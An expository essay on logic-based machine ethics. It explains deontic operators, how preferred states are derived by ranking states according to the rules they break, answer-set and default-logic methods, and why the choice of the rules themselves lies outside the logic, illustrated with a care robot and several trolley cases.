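# What Logic Can and Cannot Settle in Machine Ethics: Deriving Preferred States from Rules, and Justifying the Rules

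## What a logic-based method in machine ethics takes as given

Machine ethics, a field shared by computer science and moral philosophy, studies how to build machines whose behavior toward people is ethically acceptable. The field has produced programs as well as essays. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) collects 49 papers that describe 48 machines with some form of ethics built in.

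Many of these machines use logic. A designer writes ethical rules in a formal language and adds a description of the situation, and a program then works out which available action leads to the outcome the rules favor. This reasoning can be entirely rigorous, but it starts from rules that somebody has already chosen. The philosophical question is whether logic can help justify that choice or whether the justification must come from elsewhere.

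Many machines affect people without containing any ethical rules. The philosopher James Moor calls an aircraft autopilot an implicit ethical agent because its designers cared about landing passengers safely but put no ethical rules in its software. An explicit ethical agent, in his terms, has ethical premises that an inspector could find in its program or its reasoning. Logic-based systems are explicit in this sense, so an inspector can identify exactly what they assume.

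### States, rules and entailment

A borrowed car is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Anna borrows a friend's car and promises to return it by noon. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) uses much the same case.)

A *state* is a complete description, for the purpose at hand, of how things would be after an available action. For example, the car is in the friend's drive at noon in one state and still outside Anna's office in another. *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (Bench-Capon, 2019) models the fable of the ant and the grasshopper with states that record only whether the agent is alive, whether it has no food, enough food or a surplus, and whether it is summer or winter. The states don't record whether the grasshopper regrets its idle summer, so no rule in the model can depend on that.

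A *rule* is a general statement of what is required, forbidden or permitted, used as a premise, such as "Return what you borrow by the time agreed." The *rule set* is all the ethical rules given to a system, with any priorities among them. If Anna has had three glasses of wine and would have to drive to return something she borrowed, the rule about returning it conflicts with a rule against driving after drinking. The rule set may or may not settle which one takes priority.

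Premises *entail* a conclusion when the conclusion cannot be false while all the premises are true. The rule about borrowed things, together with the facts that Anna borrowed the car and agreed on noon, entails that Anna must return the car by noon. A *derivation* is a step-by-step proof or computation that gets from the premises to the conclusion. The designer ultimately wants to derive a *preferred state*, a reachable state that no other reachable state ranks above in the ranking derived from the rules. Deriving that ranking requires some additional formal tools.

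Computers are good at working out what a set of statements entails, and they do it the same way whatever the subject. *Prohibitions in Machines Ethics* (Blackson, 2019) illustrates this with characters from the film *Pulp Fiction*. The program is given the facts that Vincent loves Mia and that Marcellus loves Mia, along with the rule that X is jealous of Y if there is someone they both love. Asked whether Vincent is jealous of Marcellus, it returns "yes". It also derives that Vincent is jealous of himself, because the rule doesn't require X and Y to be different people. The program applies the rule without checking whether it is a good account of jealousy.

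Blackson then applies the same method to an ethical case. A public-safety machine stands on a bridge beside an innocent bystander while a train heads for five people on the track. From its stored beliefs, the machine derives two plans, to ignore the danger or to throw the bystander onto the track. Blackson adds one prohibition, which marks any plan as unacceptable if it involves killing an innocent bystander. The machine derives that the second plan would do so and rejects it. Without the prohibition, the machine would keep both plans.

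### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Ordinary logic has operators for "not", "and" and "if". *Deontic logic* adds three more. O(p) means "it is obligatory that p", P(p) means "it is permitted that p", and F(p) means "it is forbidden that p". For example, Anna is obligated to return a car by noon, permitted to return it at eleven, and forbidden to sell it.

One of these operators is enough to define the other two:

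- P(p) means the same as not-O(not-p): Anna may return the car at eleven if she has no obligation to avoid returning it at eleven.
- F(p) means the same as O(not-p): selling the car is forbidden if not selling it is obligatory.

"Permitted" in this sense includes obligatory acts, so Anna is permitted to return the car. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry uses a separate term, "optional", for acts that a person may either do or leave undone. Washing the car first would be optional.

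The best-known system, standard deontic logic, adds very little to these definitions. If p ought to be, then it is not the case that not-p ought to be. If it ought to be that p implies q, and p ought to be, then q ought to be. Anything that logic alone can prove ought to be the case. This last principle applies only to logical truths, so it does not allow a step from "p is true" to "p ought to be true". The obligations it produces are empty, such as the obligation that Anna either returns the car or does not. Somebody has to supply a rule before the logic can derive an obligation with any content.

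### A method with three ingredients

Call a method *parsimonious* if it uses only facts, rules and a logic, with no theory of what makes rules correct. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, set out a clear example. They propose that robots perform only those actions that a proof shows to be permissible in a "human-selected deontic logic". Human overseers choose an ethical code, by which they mean simply a collection of ethical rules and principles. Engineers then translate the code into formulas and add two further sets. One describes the particular place where the robot works, down to the floor plan. The other describes general matters such as time, events and actions, and it contains no ethics. In symbols, with C for the code, D for the domain and Ω for the general background, the robot looks for a proof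 that

D ∪ C ∪ Ω ⊢ p

where ⊢ means "proves" and p says that the action is permissible. Of the three sets on the left, only C has any ethical content.

Bringsjord and colleagues work through an example set in an intensive care unit in an imagined 2020. One robot looks after a patient on life support who is likely to recover. A second robot looks after a patient in extreme pain whose medication is very expensive. The first robot could disconnect its patient to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists, and the second could delay the medication to save the hospital money. Bringsjord and colleagues write down four candidate codes. Code J is a harsh utilitarian code under which the first robot ought to disconnect its patient, and J* extends it by requiring the second robot to delay the medication. Code O requires the second robot not to delay the medication, and O* extends O by requiring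 the first robot to keep its patient alive.

They also grade the four possible outcomes, from the best (both patients get proper care) to the worst (one dies and the other lies in pain). For each code, a theorem prover then searches for a proof that the best outcome comes about if the robots fulfill their stringent obligations. It finds one only for O*. Code O fails because it doesn't mention the life support.

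The logic selects the humane code over the brutal ones because of the grades that people assigned to the outcomes. If people had given the top grade to the outcome in which both robots do the unsavory thing, the same search would have selected J*. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the best outcome as "presumably human-desired".

### Why the method appeals

Bringsjord and colleagues state that they have no preference among ethical theories. The overseers in their approach could mix theories, using a utilitarian rule for painkiller doses and a duty-based rule for mercy killing. Tolmeijer and colleagues place a little under a tenth of the papers they surveyed in a category for systems that leave the choice of theory to whoever deploys them. Leaving this choice open is an advantage for a hospital network that operates in several countries, or a team whose members disagree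 about moral philosophy.

The method's neutrality is limited because it suits moral theories that produce general rules. A particularist, who holds that moral rules are only rules of thumb and that each situation needs its own judgment, has no such rules to give the engineers. The vocabulary used to describe states can also favor some theories over others. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, complains that most systems evaluate actions without the agent's purpose, so they cannot distinguish reducing pollution out of duty from reducing it for good publicity. A Kantian would want that distinction, but no choice of rules can supply it if the formal language cannot express purposes.

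The other practical attraction is that people can inspect the policy. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, built a small reasoning program in C that keeps its ethical policy in a table, separate from the comparison code. The table lists items such as protection of life, truthfulness and privacy, with a priority or a strict status for each. Anyone can read it, and an institution that ranks privacy higher can change an entry without touching the rest. Two institutions could run the same engine, get different decisions, and point to the line where their tables differ. *Embedded Ethics: Some Technical and Ethical Challenges* makes a modest version of this claim, which seems right, that writing a judgment formally leaves it subjective but makes it easier to locate.

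Logic also lets a developer try to prove that a robot will behave properly. A proof covers every case that satisfies its premises, whereas a robot that passes a thousand tests may still fail the next one. Bringsjord and colleagues rest much of their argument on this difference, since a hospital has to trust the robot before an emergency.

Drechsler and Plump say that their guarantees hold only relative to the chosen specification and the model of the world, and they warn against mistaking a formal ethical model for a proof of "the correct ethics". Tolmeijer and colleagues likewise note that evaluation by proof assumes that a correct, widely accepted specification already exists.

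### Where the rules come from

None of these papers claims that the system finds its own first rules. Bench-Capon is the most direct, writing that the rule-following agents he discusses "will not discover, or be the source of, the rules they follow". The designer identifies the rules, and any philosophical sophistication lies with the designer, who might draw on Kant, a social contract, principles that nobody could reasonably reject, or divine command. The agent would behave the same way whichever of these was the basis for a given rule.

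Bringsjord and colleagues treat dependence on a human-made code as a limit of the whole approach. They write that the method is "impotent" if humans cannot formulate such a code for the robots in question. Olson also argues, for a different reason, that machine ethics has to supply moral axioms and ways of reasoning from them, and he goes on to ask, "what are the moral axioms?" He argues that a machine that inferred its norms from facts about behavior would be deriving an *ought* from an *is*, which Hume's law rules out.

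### Four questions about one rule

Suppose a hospital gives its robots the rule "Never delay pain medication to save money." A visitor who asks "Why?" could mean any of four things.

- *What follows from the rule?* The patient in bed 4 is in pain and the only reason to wait is cost, so the robot must deliver the drug now. Logic answers this question.
- *How did the rule come to be adopted?* Perhaps the ethics committee voted for it after a complaint, or perhaps an engineer copied it from another hospital's system. The answer is a piece of history.
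- *Who was entitled to adopt it?* The candidates include the committee, the health ministry, the manufacturer and the patients. This is a matter for law and political philosophy.
- *Is it correct?* The visitor wants to know whether there is good reason to accept the rule at all. An answer to this is what *justification* means when the thing to be justified is a rule.

Whether people accept a rule, whether its maker had the authority to set it, and whether it is morally right are separate questions, and answering one doesn't settle the others. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that until about 150 years ago people across considerable parts of the world agreed that slavery was morally acceptable, and their agreement did not make it so. A legislature acting within its powers can pass a wicked law, and an engineer can add an excellent rule to the code without any authority to do so.

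The word "justify" makes two claims easy to confuse. When a system prints its derivation, it justifies the verdict in terms of the rule, and people may then call the robot's action justified without qualification. That second claim also requires the rule to be correct, which the derivation does not show.

### Validity and soundness

Logicians have a standard pair of terms for this gap. By the definitions in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its form rules out the combination of true premises and a false conclusion. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are in fact true. Here is an argument in the spirit of code J:

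1. Whenever disconnecting one patient would supply organs that save five people, a robot ought to disconnect that patient.
2. Disconnecting this patient would supply organs that save five people.
3. So a robot ought to disconnect this patient.

The argument is valid, and a theorem prover would accept it without trouble. Hardly anyone would call it sound, because hardly anyone accepts the first premise. (Some philosophers doubt that rules can be true or false in the way that factual statements are. They can read "correct" for "true" where a premise is a rule, and the distinction survives.)

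According to Pryor's *Vocabulary Describing Arguments*, a critic who rejects an argument's conclusion has to say either that it does not follow from the premises or that at least one premise is false. Once a machine has checked the proof, the first objection is largely ruled out, so the dispute moves to the premises.

Some of those disputes will be about facts. Drechsler and Plump describe an assistant that uses misleading emotional pressure to steer a user. If the system's classifier has labeled this as harmless persuasion, the reasoner can derive a decision that is formally correct but wrong. Better sensors and classifiers might fix that, but they would not fix an argument that applies a bad rule to correct facts.

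If a valid derivation leads to a plainly wrong verdict, at least one of the premises is wrong, though we can't tell which from the derivation alone. The premises can also be wrong when the verdict is right. Suppose the rule is "Always do whatever costs the hospital most" and prompt delivery of the drug is the most expensive option. It follows that the robot ought to deliver the drug promptly, which is the right verdict even though the rule is absurd.

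## How a preferred state is derived from given rules

Once people have supplied the rules, a program can find the preferred state by listing the states that the available actions would bring about and checking each state against each rule. It then removes or ranks the states according to the rules they break, and returns every state that no other state beats.

Consider a care robot whose patient refuses a dose of medicine that she needs. The robot has three rules:

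- R1: Prevent serious harm.
- R2: Act only as the patient has agreed.
- R3: Do not deceive.

Suppose the robot can't persuade her for now. It can still accept her refusal, call a nurse against her wishes, or hide the drug in her food. Suppose also that missing the dose would seriously harm her, and that she would take it if the robot called the nurse or hid the drug.

| State | What the robot does | Rules that the state breaks |
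|---|---|---|
| A | Accepts the refusal | R1 |
| B | Calls a nurse against her wishes | R2 |
| C | Hides the drug in her food | R2 and R3 |
| D (not yet reachable) | Persuades her to take the dose | None |

Filling in the last column takes some judgment. For example, whether calling a nurse breaks R2 depends on what the patient agreed to when she accepted the robot's care.

### Ranking states by the rules they break

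Let V(w) be the set of rules that state w breaks. If a rule has the form "if b, then h", a state breaks it when b is true in that state and h is false. The ranking compares these sets:

w is at least as good as u if V(w) ⊆ V(u)

A state w is at least as good as a state u if u breaks every rule that w breaks. If u also breaks a rule that w does not, w *dominates* u. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) uses this ranking with an added clause for exceptions.

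In the example, V(B) = {R2} and V(C) = {R2, R3}, so B dominates C, and the rules exclude hiding the drug. V(A) = {R1}, and neither V(A) nor V(B) contains the other, so neither state dominates the other. Both are preferred states, and this ranking alone isn't enough to choose between them. If the robot finds a way to persuade the patient, D becomes reachable. V(D) is empty, so D dominates the other three states and is the only preferred one.

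We can rank B above C without deciding how bad deception is, because C has B's fault and one more. Counting violations would also put B above C, but it would rank a state that breaks one grave rule above a state that breaks two trivial ones, while the inclusion ranking leaves such pairs unranked.

The result depends on how the designer divides up the rules. Suppose an engineer merges R2 and R3 into a single rule: "Be honest with the patient and act only as she has agreed." This rule requires the same conduct as the two separate rules, but B and C now break exactly the same rule. They therefore rank equally even though C is worse, and the robot may hide the drug.

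Exceptions cause a different problem, which Parent illustrates with the philosopher John Horty's example about table manners. One rule is not to eat with your fingers. Another is to eat with your fingers if you are served asparagus. Someone who eats asparagus by hand breaks the first rule as written, while someone who gets no asparagus and uses a fork breaks neither. The plain ranking therefore puts the state without asparagus higher, which suggests that nobody ought to be served asparagus.

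Parent's added clause removes this result. A state does not count as breaking a general rule if it meets the condition of a more specific rule that overrides the general one. One rule overrides another when the two demand incompatible things, the overriding rule has the narrower condition, and a person could meet that condition while obeying the general rule. The last requirement stops "If you kill, kill gently" from overriding "Do not kill", since nobody can kill while obeying the general rule. With the clause, neither diner breaks any rules.

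### Removing states

Some programs delete rule-breaking states instead of ranking them. Many of these use answer set programming. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) introduces this method for readers in machine ethics. The programmer writes facts, rules that derive new statements from old ones, and constraints that list statements that cannot all be true together. A solver returns "answer sets", collections of statements that fit the program. Each answer set can describe one reachable state.

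Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, write obligations as constraints. If p is obligatory, the program rejects every answer set in which p does not hold. This works well when some state satisfies all the rules. When the care robot can reach only A, B and C, three such constraints would rule out all of these states, so the program would have to switch off one constraint. Gupta and colleagues allow a program to include or exclude norms selectively.

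In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) point out that rules of conduct differ from most other constraints because people can break them. They write these rules as weak constraints, each with a weight and a level, and reserve hard constraints for consistency and for things that can't happen. The solver minimizes the total weight of violations at the highest level, then does the same at each lower level in turn.

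In one of their examples, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child has an emergency. A hard constraint rules out doing both. The duty to help the child has level 3 and the promise has level 2, so the solver returns a single answer set, in which she must help the child. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026), an agent also chooses the decision with the smallest weighted total of violations. In both systems the designer has to supply the weights or levels along with the rules.

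### From a ranking to an obligation

A ranking of states also determines what is obligatory. The standard account, which goes back to work by Bengt Hansson in 1969 and David Lewis in 1973, uses a conditional operator. O(q/p) means "q is obligatory given p", and the truth condition is as follows:

O(q/p) is true if q is true in all the best p-states

A p-state is a state in which p is true. If p is "the robot acts against the patient's wishes", the p-states are B and C. The best of these is B, where the robot deceives nobody. So if the robot acts against her wishes, it ought not to deceive her.

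Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies once somebody has broken another rule. Standard deontic logic handles such obligations badly. Hatschka and colleagues discuss a cottage that must have no fence, but whose fence must be white if there is one. Having a white fence implies having a fence, so in standard deontic logic an obligation to have a white fence implies an obligation to have a fence, which contradicts the rule against fences. The preference account avoids the contradiction by ranking no fence as best overall and a white fence as best among the states with a fence.

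Parent and Benzmüller (2024) distinguish two meanings of "best" in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*. A state is *maximal* if no other state is strictly better than it. It is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other state. The difference matters whenever the ranking does not compare two states, as with A and B.

Suppose A, B and C are the reachable states. A and B are both maximal, so if the best states are the maximal ones, the robot ought not to deceive the patient, and it may either accept her refusal or call the nurse. But no state is optimal, because neither A nor B is at least as good as the other. If the best states had to be optimal, there would be none, and every statement would be trivially true in all of them. The robot would then be obligated both to give the drug and not to give it. A designer who ranks states by inclusion should therefore treat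 the maximal states as best.

Lewis also proposed a variant that does not mention best states. Under it, q is obligatory given p if p and q are both true in some state, and q is true in every p-state at least as good as that one. The obligation also holds trivially if p is true in no state. For the care robot, this makes accepting the refusal and calling the nurse each obligatory, even though the robot can't do both. Parent uses a version of this condition because it can represent a conflict of duties without making everything obligatory. Under all the definitions, the robot ought to persuade her when D is reachable.

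### Prohibitions that strike out plans

Blackson's public-safety machine, which rejects a plan to throw a bystander in front of a train, shows how deletion can work inside an agent. He uses a logic-programming model of agents associated with the computer scientist Robert Kowalski. The agent has a knowledge base, a list of statements about the world, and plans by reasoning backward from a goal.

Blackson takes an example from Kowalski about a fox who wants a crow's cheese. The fox believes that it will have the cheese if it is near the cheese and picks it up. It also believes that it will be near the cheese if the crow drops it, that the crow will drop it if the crow sings, and that the crow will sing if the fox praises the crow. Working backward from its goal, the fox reaches two statements that its knowledge base does not supply, "I praise the crow" and "I pick up the cheese," and these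 form its plan.

The goal comes from a maintenance goal, which is a standing instruction such as "If I am hungry, I have food and eat it." When the fox observes that it is hungry, having food and eating it becomes a goal to achieve. The public-safety machine's maintenance goal is to respond when a train is about to kill people, and it reaches its two plans by reasoning backward from that goal.

The machine then reasons forward from each plan to its consequences. Blackson writes the prohibition as a conditional whose second half is "false". Throwing the bystander leads to "false", so the machine can't carry out that plan consistently with its rules and drops it. The plan to ignore the danger remains, but only because Blackson's knowledge base lists ignoring the danger as a way of responding to it. Without that entry, the prohibition would have ruled out the only plan.

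An engineer who built the care robot this way would probably make R1 the maintenance goal and R2 and R3 prohibitions, which would rule out B and C. The robot would then accept the refusal, if doing so counted as a response to the risk. In the violation ranking, however, A and B were both preferred. Writing one rule as a goal and another as a prohibition gives the prohibition priority, whether or not the engineer intended this.

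### Constraints first, preferences second

In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, Saptawijaya and Pereira combine deletion and ranking. They model several versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes at the cost of another person's life. In the Bystander case, the agent can divert the trolley onto a side track where one man is standing. In the Footbridge case, the agent can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge onto the track.

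The program treats the available decisions as hypotheses and generates one scenario for each. It then works out the consequences and applies this constraint:

false ← intentional_killing

Any scenario that involves intentional killing disappears. A second stage compares the remaining scenarios by the number of people who die.

The modeled principle is the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm used as a means from harm that is a side effect. In the Bystander case, both scenarios pass the constraint because the man's death on the side track is a side effect. The second stage ranks the scenario with one death above the one with five, so the program recommends diverting the trolley. In the Footbridge case, the man's death is the means of stopping the trolley. The constraint removes that scenario, and the agent lets the trolley continue even though five people die.

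The order of the two stages matters. If the program picked the scenario with the fewest deaths before applying the constraint, it would select shoving the man, then delete that scenario and have none left, even though refraining was available.

In a third case, the Loop case, the verdict depends on how intentional killing is defined. The side track curves back toward the five people, and the trolley stops only because it hits a heavy man on the loop. The doctrine of double effect forbids diverting the trolley. The doctrine of triple effect, from the philosopher Frances Kamm, permits it, because it distinguishes acting *in order that* the man is hit from acting *because* he will be hit. Saptawijaya and Pereira can model either doctrine by changing the definition of intentional killing. They say they are not defending any of the moral views they model, and they count a verdict as appropriate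 if it matches what most people say in surveys.

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, object to how an earlier program by Pereira and coauthors identifies intentional killing. The programmer specifies, for each action, which outcomes count as intentional killing, and the program looks up the answer. On their view, this means the programmer has already done the moral reasoning. The program also has no account of causes, and each new dilemma needs a new program.

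Berreby and colleagues use four models to derive which actions are permissible. An action model describes what happens after each action, and a causal model traces which events led to which results. Neither contains any ethics. A model of the good then evaluates events, for instance by whether they violate rights, and a model of the right specifies which actions are permissible. An action is permissible if the four models together entail that it is. The model of the right can be replaced and the case rerun with the same causal facts, which makes it easier to compare ethical theories.

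Saptawijaya and Pereira's own system, QUALM, answers part of the objection because it tests whether a harm is a means instead of relying on a label. It checks whether the five people would still have been saved if the man had not been hit. If they would not, hitting him was a means to saving them.

In one example, the agent diverts the trolley in fog, believing that the side track is straight. On that belief, the five would be safe even if the trolley hit nobody, so the man's death is a side effect and the diversion is permissible under double effect. When the fog clears, the agent learns that the track loops back. The man's body was therefore needed to stop the trolley, so the diversion was impermissible under the same test. The verdict changes because of one fact about the track, while the ethical principle stays the same.

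This improves on labeling each action by hand, but it still needs a moral premise, since somebody has to decide that using a death as a means is worse than causing one as a side effect.

### Conditional obligation in higher-order logic

Parent and Benzmüller encode a whole logic of conditional obligation instead of a particular dilemma. They use Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, in which one can make general statements about properties and relations as well as about individual things. The encoding has five parts:

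1. There is a type of object called a possible world, which plays the role of a state.
2. A sentence is a function that returns "true" or "false" for each state. "The patient takes the dose" returns "true" for B, C and D.
3. Words such as "not" and "if" work state by state. "If p, then q" is true in a state unless p is true there and q is false.
4. A relation r holds between two states when the first is at least as good as the second.
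5. O(q/p) says that q is true in every best p-state, with separate definitions for the maximal and optimal readings of "best".

The obligation operator is now an abbreviation for an ordinary statement of higher-order logic, so existing software can reason about it. A tool called Sledgehammer sends the statement to several automatic provers, and another, Nitpick, looks for a small model in which the statement is false. Sledgehammer proves the axioms of the basic system, E, some of them in only a few milliseconds. Nitpick finds a model with a single state in which the maximal and optimal readings differ. That state is not ranked as good as itself, so it is maximal but not optimal.

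To use this encoding for the care robot, an engineer would list the four states and define r by comparing the sets of broken rules. The provers could then check whether an obligation follows from the ranking.

The tools also show which properties of a ranking the logic relies on. For example, Parent and Benzmüller prove that on the maximal reading, q and not-q are never both obligatory given the same possible condition, provided there is always a best state among those that meet the condition. Without that assumption, Nitpick finds a counterexample with three states. The three must beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, because otherwise at least one of them would be best. The violation ranking can't produce such a circle, since a state would have to break fewer rules than itself.

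Parent and Benzmüller also apply the encoding to an argument in population ethics. Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" is that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with very good lives. The argument assumes that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. Some philosophers avoid the conclusion by rejecting transitivity altogether. Parent and Benzmüller find that a weaker condition on the ranking of states, which only rules out circles of strictly better states, avoids the formal contradiction. They leave it to philosophers to decide whether this makes Parfit's conclusion more or less persuasive.

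### Can a rule be a premise?

All of these methods reason from rules, and there is an old objection to doing that. It takes its name from the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen, who published it in 1937. The argument runs as follows:

1. In a valid inference, the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion.
2. Only sentences that can be true or false can therefore appear in a valid inference.
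3. Rules are neither true nor false.
4. So a rule cannot be a premise or a conclusion in a valid inference.

The third step has some appeal. People can follow or ignore "Return what you borrow", but it sounds odd to call the instruction true. The logician David Makinson, whom Gupta and colleagues quote, says that "it makes no sense to describe norms as true or as false."

The conclusion is hard to believe, though, because reasoning like this looks perfectly good: "Give every patient on this ward her dose at eight. Mrs. Ortiz is a patient on this ward. So give Mrs. Ortiz her dose at eight." Jørgensen himself thought that such conclusions were as inescapable as those of any ordinary syllogism. Philosophers call the problem *Jørgensen's dilemma* because either such reasoning falls outside logic or logic is about more than truth.

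One reply distinguishes a rule from a statement about the rule. The sentence "The hospital's rules require a dose at eight" is true or false even if the rule itself is neither. *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) takes this kind of approach to law, drawing on the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen. It does not treat laws as propositions, and it describes deontic logic as a logic *on* norms instead of a logic *of* norms.

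Gupta and colleagues reply that a norm is a constraint on possible worlds. If p is obligatory in one world, then p holds in every world "accessible" from it, and the claim that p holds in those worlds is true or false in the ordinary way. But if accessible worlds are just the ones that comply with the norms, we can use this account to compute with norms without settling whether the norms themselves can be true.

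The violation ranking requires even fewer assumptions about the rules. It uses them to sort states, and "State C breaks R3" is true or false whatever we think about R3. Input/output logic, which Makinson developed with Leendert van der Torre, makes the same idea explicit. It represents each norm as a pair consisting of a condition and what the norm requires under that condition, without asserting that the pair is true. A procedure then takes the facts and returns the requirements that apply.

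A moral realist, who thinks some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes, can reject the third step. On that view, "Deceiving patients is wrong" may be as true as "Aspirin thins the blood" and can serve as a premise like any other true claim.

Any of these replies lets a machine reason from rules, but they differ in what the machine proves. If the premises are statements about the hospital's rules, the conclusion is only that the hospital's rules require a dose at eight. To conclude that the robot ought to deliver the dose, an engineer must also accept the rules. The realist can draw that conclusion directly, but it is established only if the moral premise is true.

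### What a correct derivation guarantees

If a program correctly derives that w is a preferred state under the violation ranking, then no listed state dominates w. That is, no listed state keeps every rule that w keeps and at least one that w breaks. For a conditional obligation, a correct derivation guarantees that q is true in all the best p-states on the list. Both guarantees are relative to the rules, the description of the states and the definition of the ranking.

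The list may leave out something the robot could do. If an engineer forgot about persuasion, the program would return A and B, and a proof checker would find no mistake. Adding D to the list changes the answer even though all three rules stay the same. Adding a rule can also overturn an earlier conclusion. Parent's system concludes from "Do not eat with your fingers" alone that you shouldn't eat asparagus with your fingers, and it withdraws that conclusion when someone adds the asparagus rule.

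The description may also be false. Blackson notes that an agent can reasonably believe a white object is red if it doesn't know the object is under a red light. Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic allows for false beliefs by including an operator for what each agent believes. A decision is *subjectively* optimal if it minimizes weighted violations according to the agent's beliefs, and *objectively* optimal if it does so according to the facts.

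Suppose the care robot wrongly believes that the patient can safely skip a dose. According to that belief, accepting her refusal breaks no rule, and the robot correctly derives that A is the only preferred state among A, B and C. In fact, A breaks R1. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two kinds of optimality coincide under conditions they call locality and truthfulness. When those conditions hold, existing optimization software can find the best decision. The proof can't show whether they hold for a particular robot, because that depends on its sensors and surroundings.

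The prover has to be reliable as well. A proof system is sound if everything it proves follows from the premises, and complete if it can prove everything that follows from them. (A sound argument must also have true premises.) If the system is sound, an engineer can trust a proof that the program finds. But if the program finds no proof that an action is permissible, the action may be impermissible, the system may be incomplete, or the search may have stopped too early.

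Parent and Benzmüller report soundness and completeness theorems for system E and several of its extensions. They also rely on an earlier result that their encoding is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. With results like these, an engineer can be confident that the software computes the intended logic.

Finally, a correct derivation can yield more than one preferred state. With finitely many rules and at least one reachable state, there is always a preferred state, because the set of broken rules can shrink only finitely many times. But different sequences of shrinking sets can end at different states. When the care robot cannot persuade its patient, for example, both A and B are preferred, and the robot still has to choose one.

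## When the rules leave the preferred state open

When the care robot's patient refuses her medicine, accepting the refusal (state A) breaks R1 (prevent serious harm). Calling a nurse against her wishes (state B) breaks R2 (act only as the patient has agreed). Hiding the drug in her food (state C) breaks both R2 and R3 (do not deceive), so B dominates C. The choice between A and B stays open.

A and B each break one rule, so counting broken rules doesn't settle which is preferred. An engineer has to add something to the rule set to get a single answer.

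### Priorities and weights

One possible addition is a *priority ordering*, which specifies which rule prevails when two conflict. If R1 comes first, the robot discards A, because A breaks R1 and the robot can reach states that keep it. B is the better of the two remaining states, so the robot calls the nurse. If R2 comes first, the robot discards B and C and accepts the refusal.

The engineer could instead give each rule a weight and prefer the state whose broken rules have the lowest total weight.

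| Weights for R1, R2, R3 | A | B | C | Preferred state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | B |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | A |

Neither the three rules nor the facts about the patient favor one row over the other. Somebody has to decide whether preventing harm matters more than respecting a refusal. That decision is a further normative premise, like the rules.

Agreeing that R1 matters most may not settle which state is preferred. Suppose no nurse is on duty, so the robot can reach only A and C. Under a strict ordering with R1 first, the robot hides the drug, because no number of lesser violations can outweigh a breach of R1. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 produce a tie. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, the violations total 3 in A and 4 in C, so the robot accepts the refusal. All three designs rank R1 highest, but they differ in how two lesser violations together compare with a breach of R1.

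*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) builds a ranking of principles into the design of another hospital robot. The robot looks after up to three patients in separate rooms and has to choose between answering a request and recharging its battery. If it only maximized expected utility, it might leave a patient who needs resuscitation and recharge so that it has enough power for several later emergencies. Baum and colleagues think people would not trust such a robot, so their design first filters the options through moral principles, and the robot then picks the most useful option that remains.

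The principles are grouped into ranked classes. In each situation, the filter finds the highest class with a principle that applies and keeps only the options that all the applicable principles in that class permit. If R1 and R2 were in the same class, the care robot would have no options left, since R1 permits only B and C and R2 permits only A. Baum and colleagues recognize that this can happen, and they advise designers who want the robot to keep operating to ensure that principles in the same class always jointly permit at least one option.

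Baum and colleagues also mention a more permissive filter, which keeps any option that at least one of the top principles permits. With R1 and R2 in the top class, that filter would keep all three options, including hiding the drug. Putting R1 alone at the top would not exclude hiding the drug either, because the filter ignores lower classes once a higher one applies. So a designer has to choose both a ranking and how to use it. Baum and colleagues take the principles and their ranking as inputs, assuming that somebody has already chosen and justified them.

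### Priorities derived from other rules

Some logics derive priorities from rules instead of starting from a fixed ranking. They treat rules as *defaults*, which apply unless something defeats them. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, take an example from Plato's *Republic*: people ought to return what they have borrowed, but perhaps not a weapon whose owner has since gone mad.

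One set of defaults can support several rival sets of conclusions, which logicians call extensions. Piazza and Sabatini give an example with three defaults. The first allows the conclusion p if it is consistent to assume q is false, the second allows q if it is consistent to assume r is false, and the third allows r if it is consistent to assume p is false. There are three extensions, one built on each conclusion. A *credulous* reasoner accepts a conclusion if it belongs to at least one extension, while a *skeptical* reasoner accepts only what belongs to all of them. Piazza and Sabatini favor credulous reasoning about norms because they think skeptical reasoning throws out too many obligations.

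If an engineer wrote R1 and R2 as defaults, one extension would require the robot to make sure the patient gets her dose, and another would require it to accept her refusal. A credulous robot would find support for each course of action and a skeptical robot for neither, so either robot would still need some way to choose.

The philosopher John Horty, whose asparagus example raised the problem of exceptions, did much to connect norms with defaults. In his work, the conclusion of a default can itself be a priority between two other defaults. For the care robot, an engineer might add this rule:

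P1: If the patient understands the risk, R2 takes priority over R1.

If the patient is lucid and well informed, the robot can derive that R2 comes first, so it accepts her refusal. If she is confused, P1 does not apply. Unlike a fixed ranking, this lets the priority change from one patient to the next.

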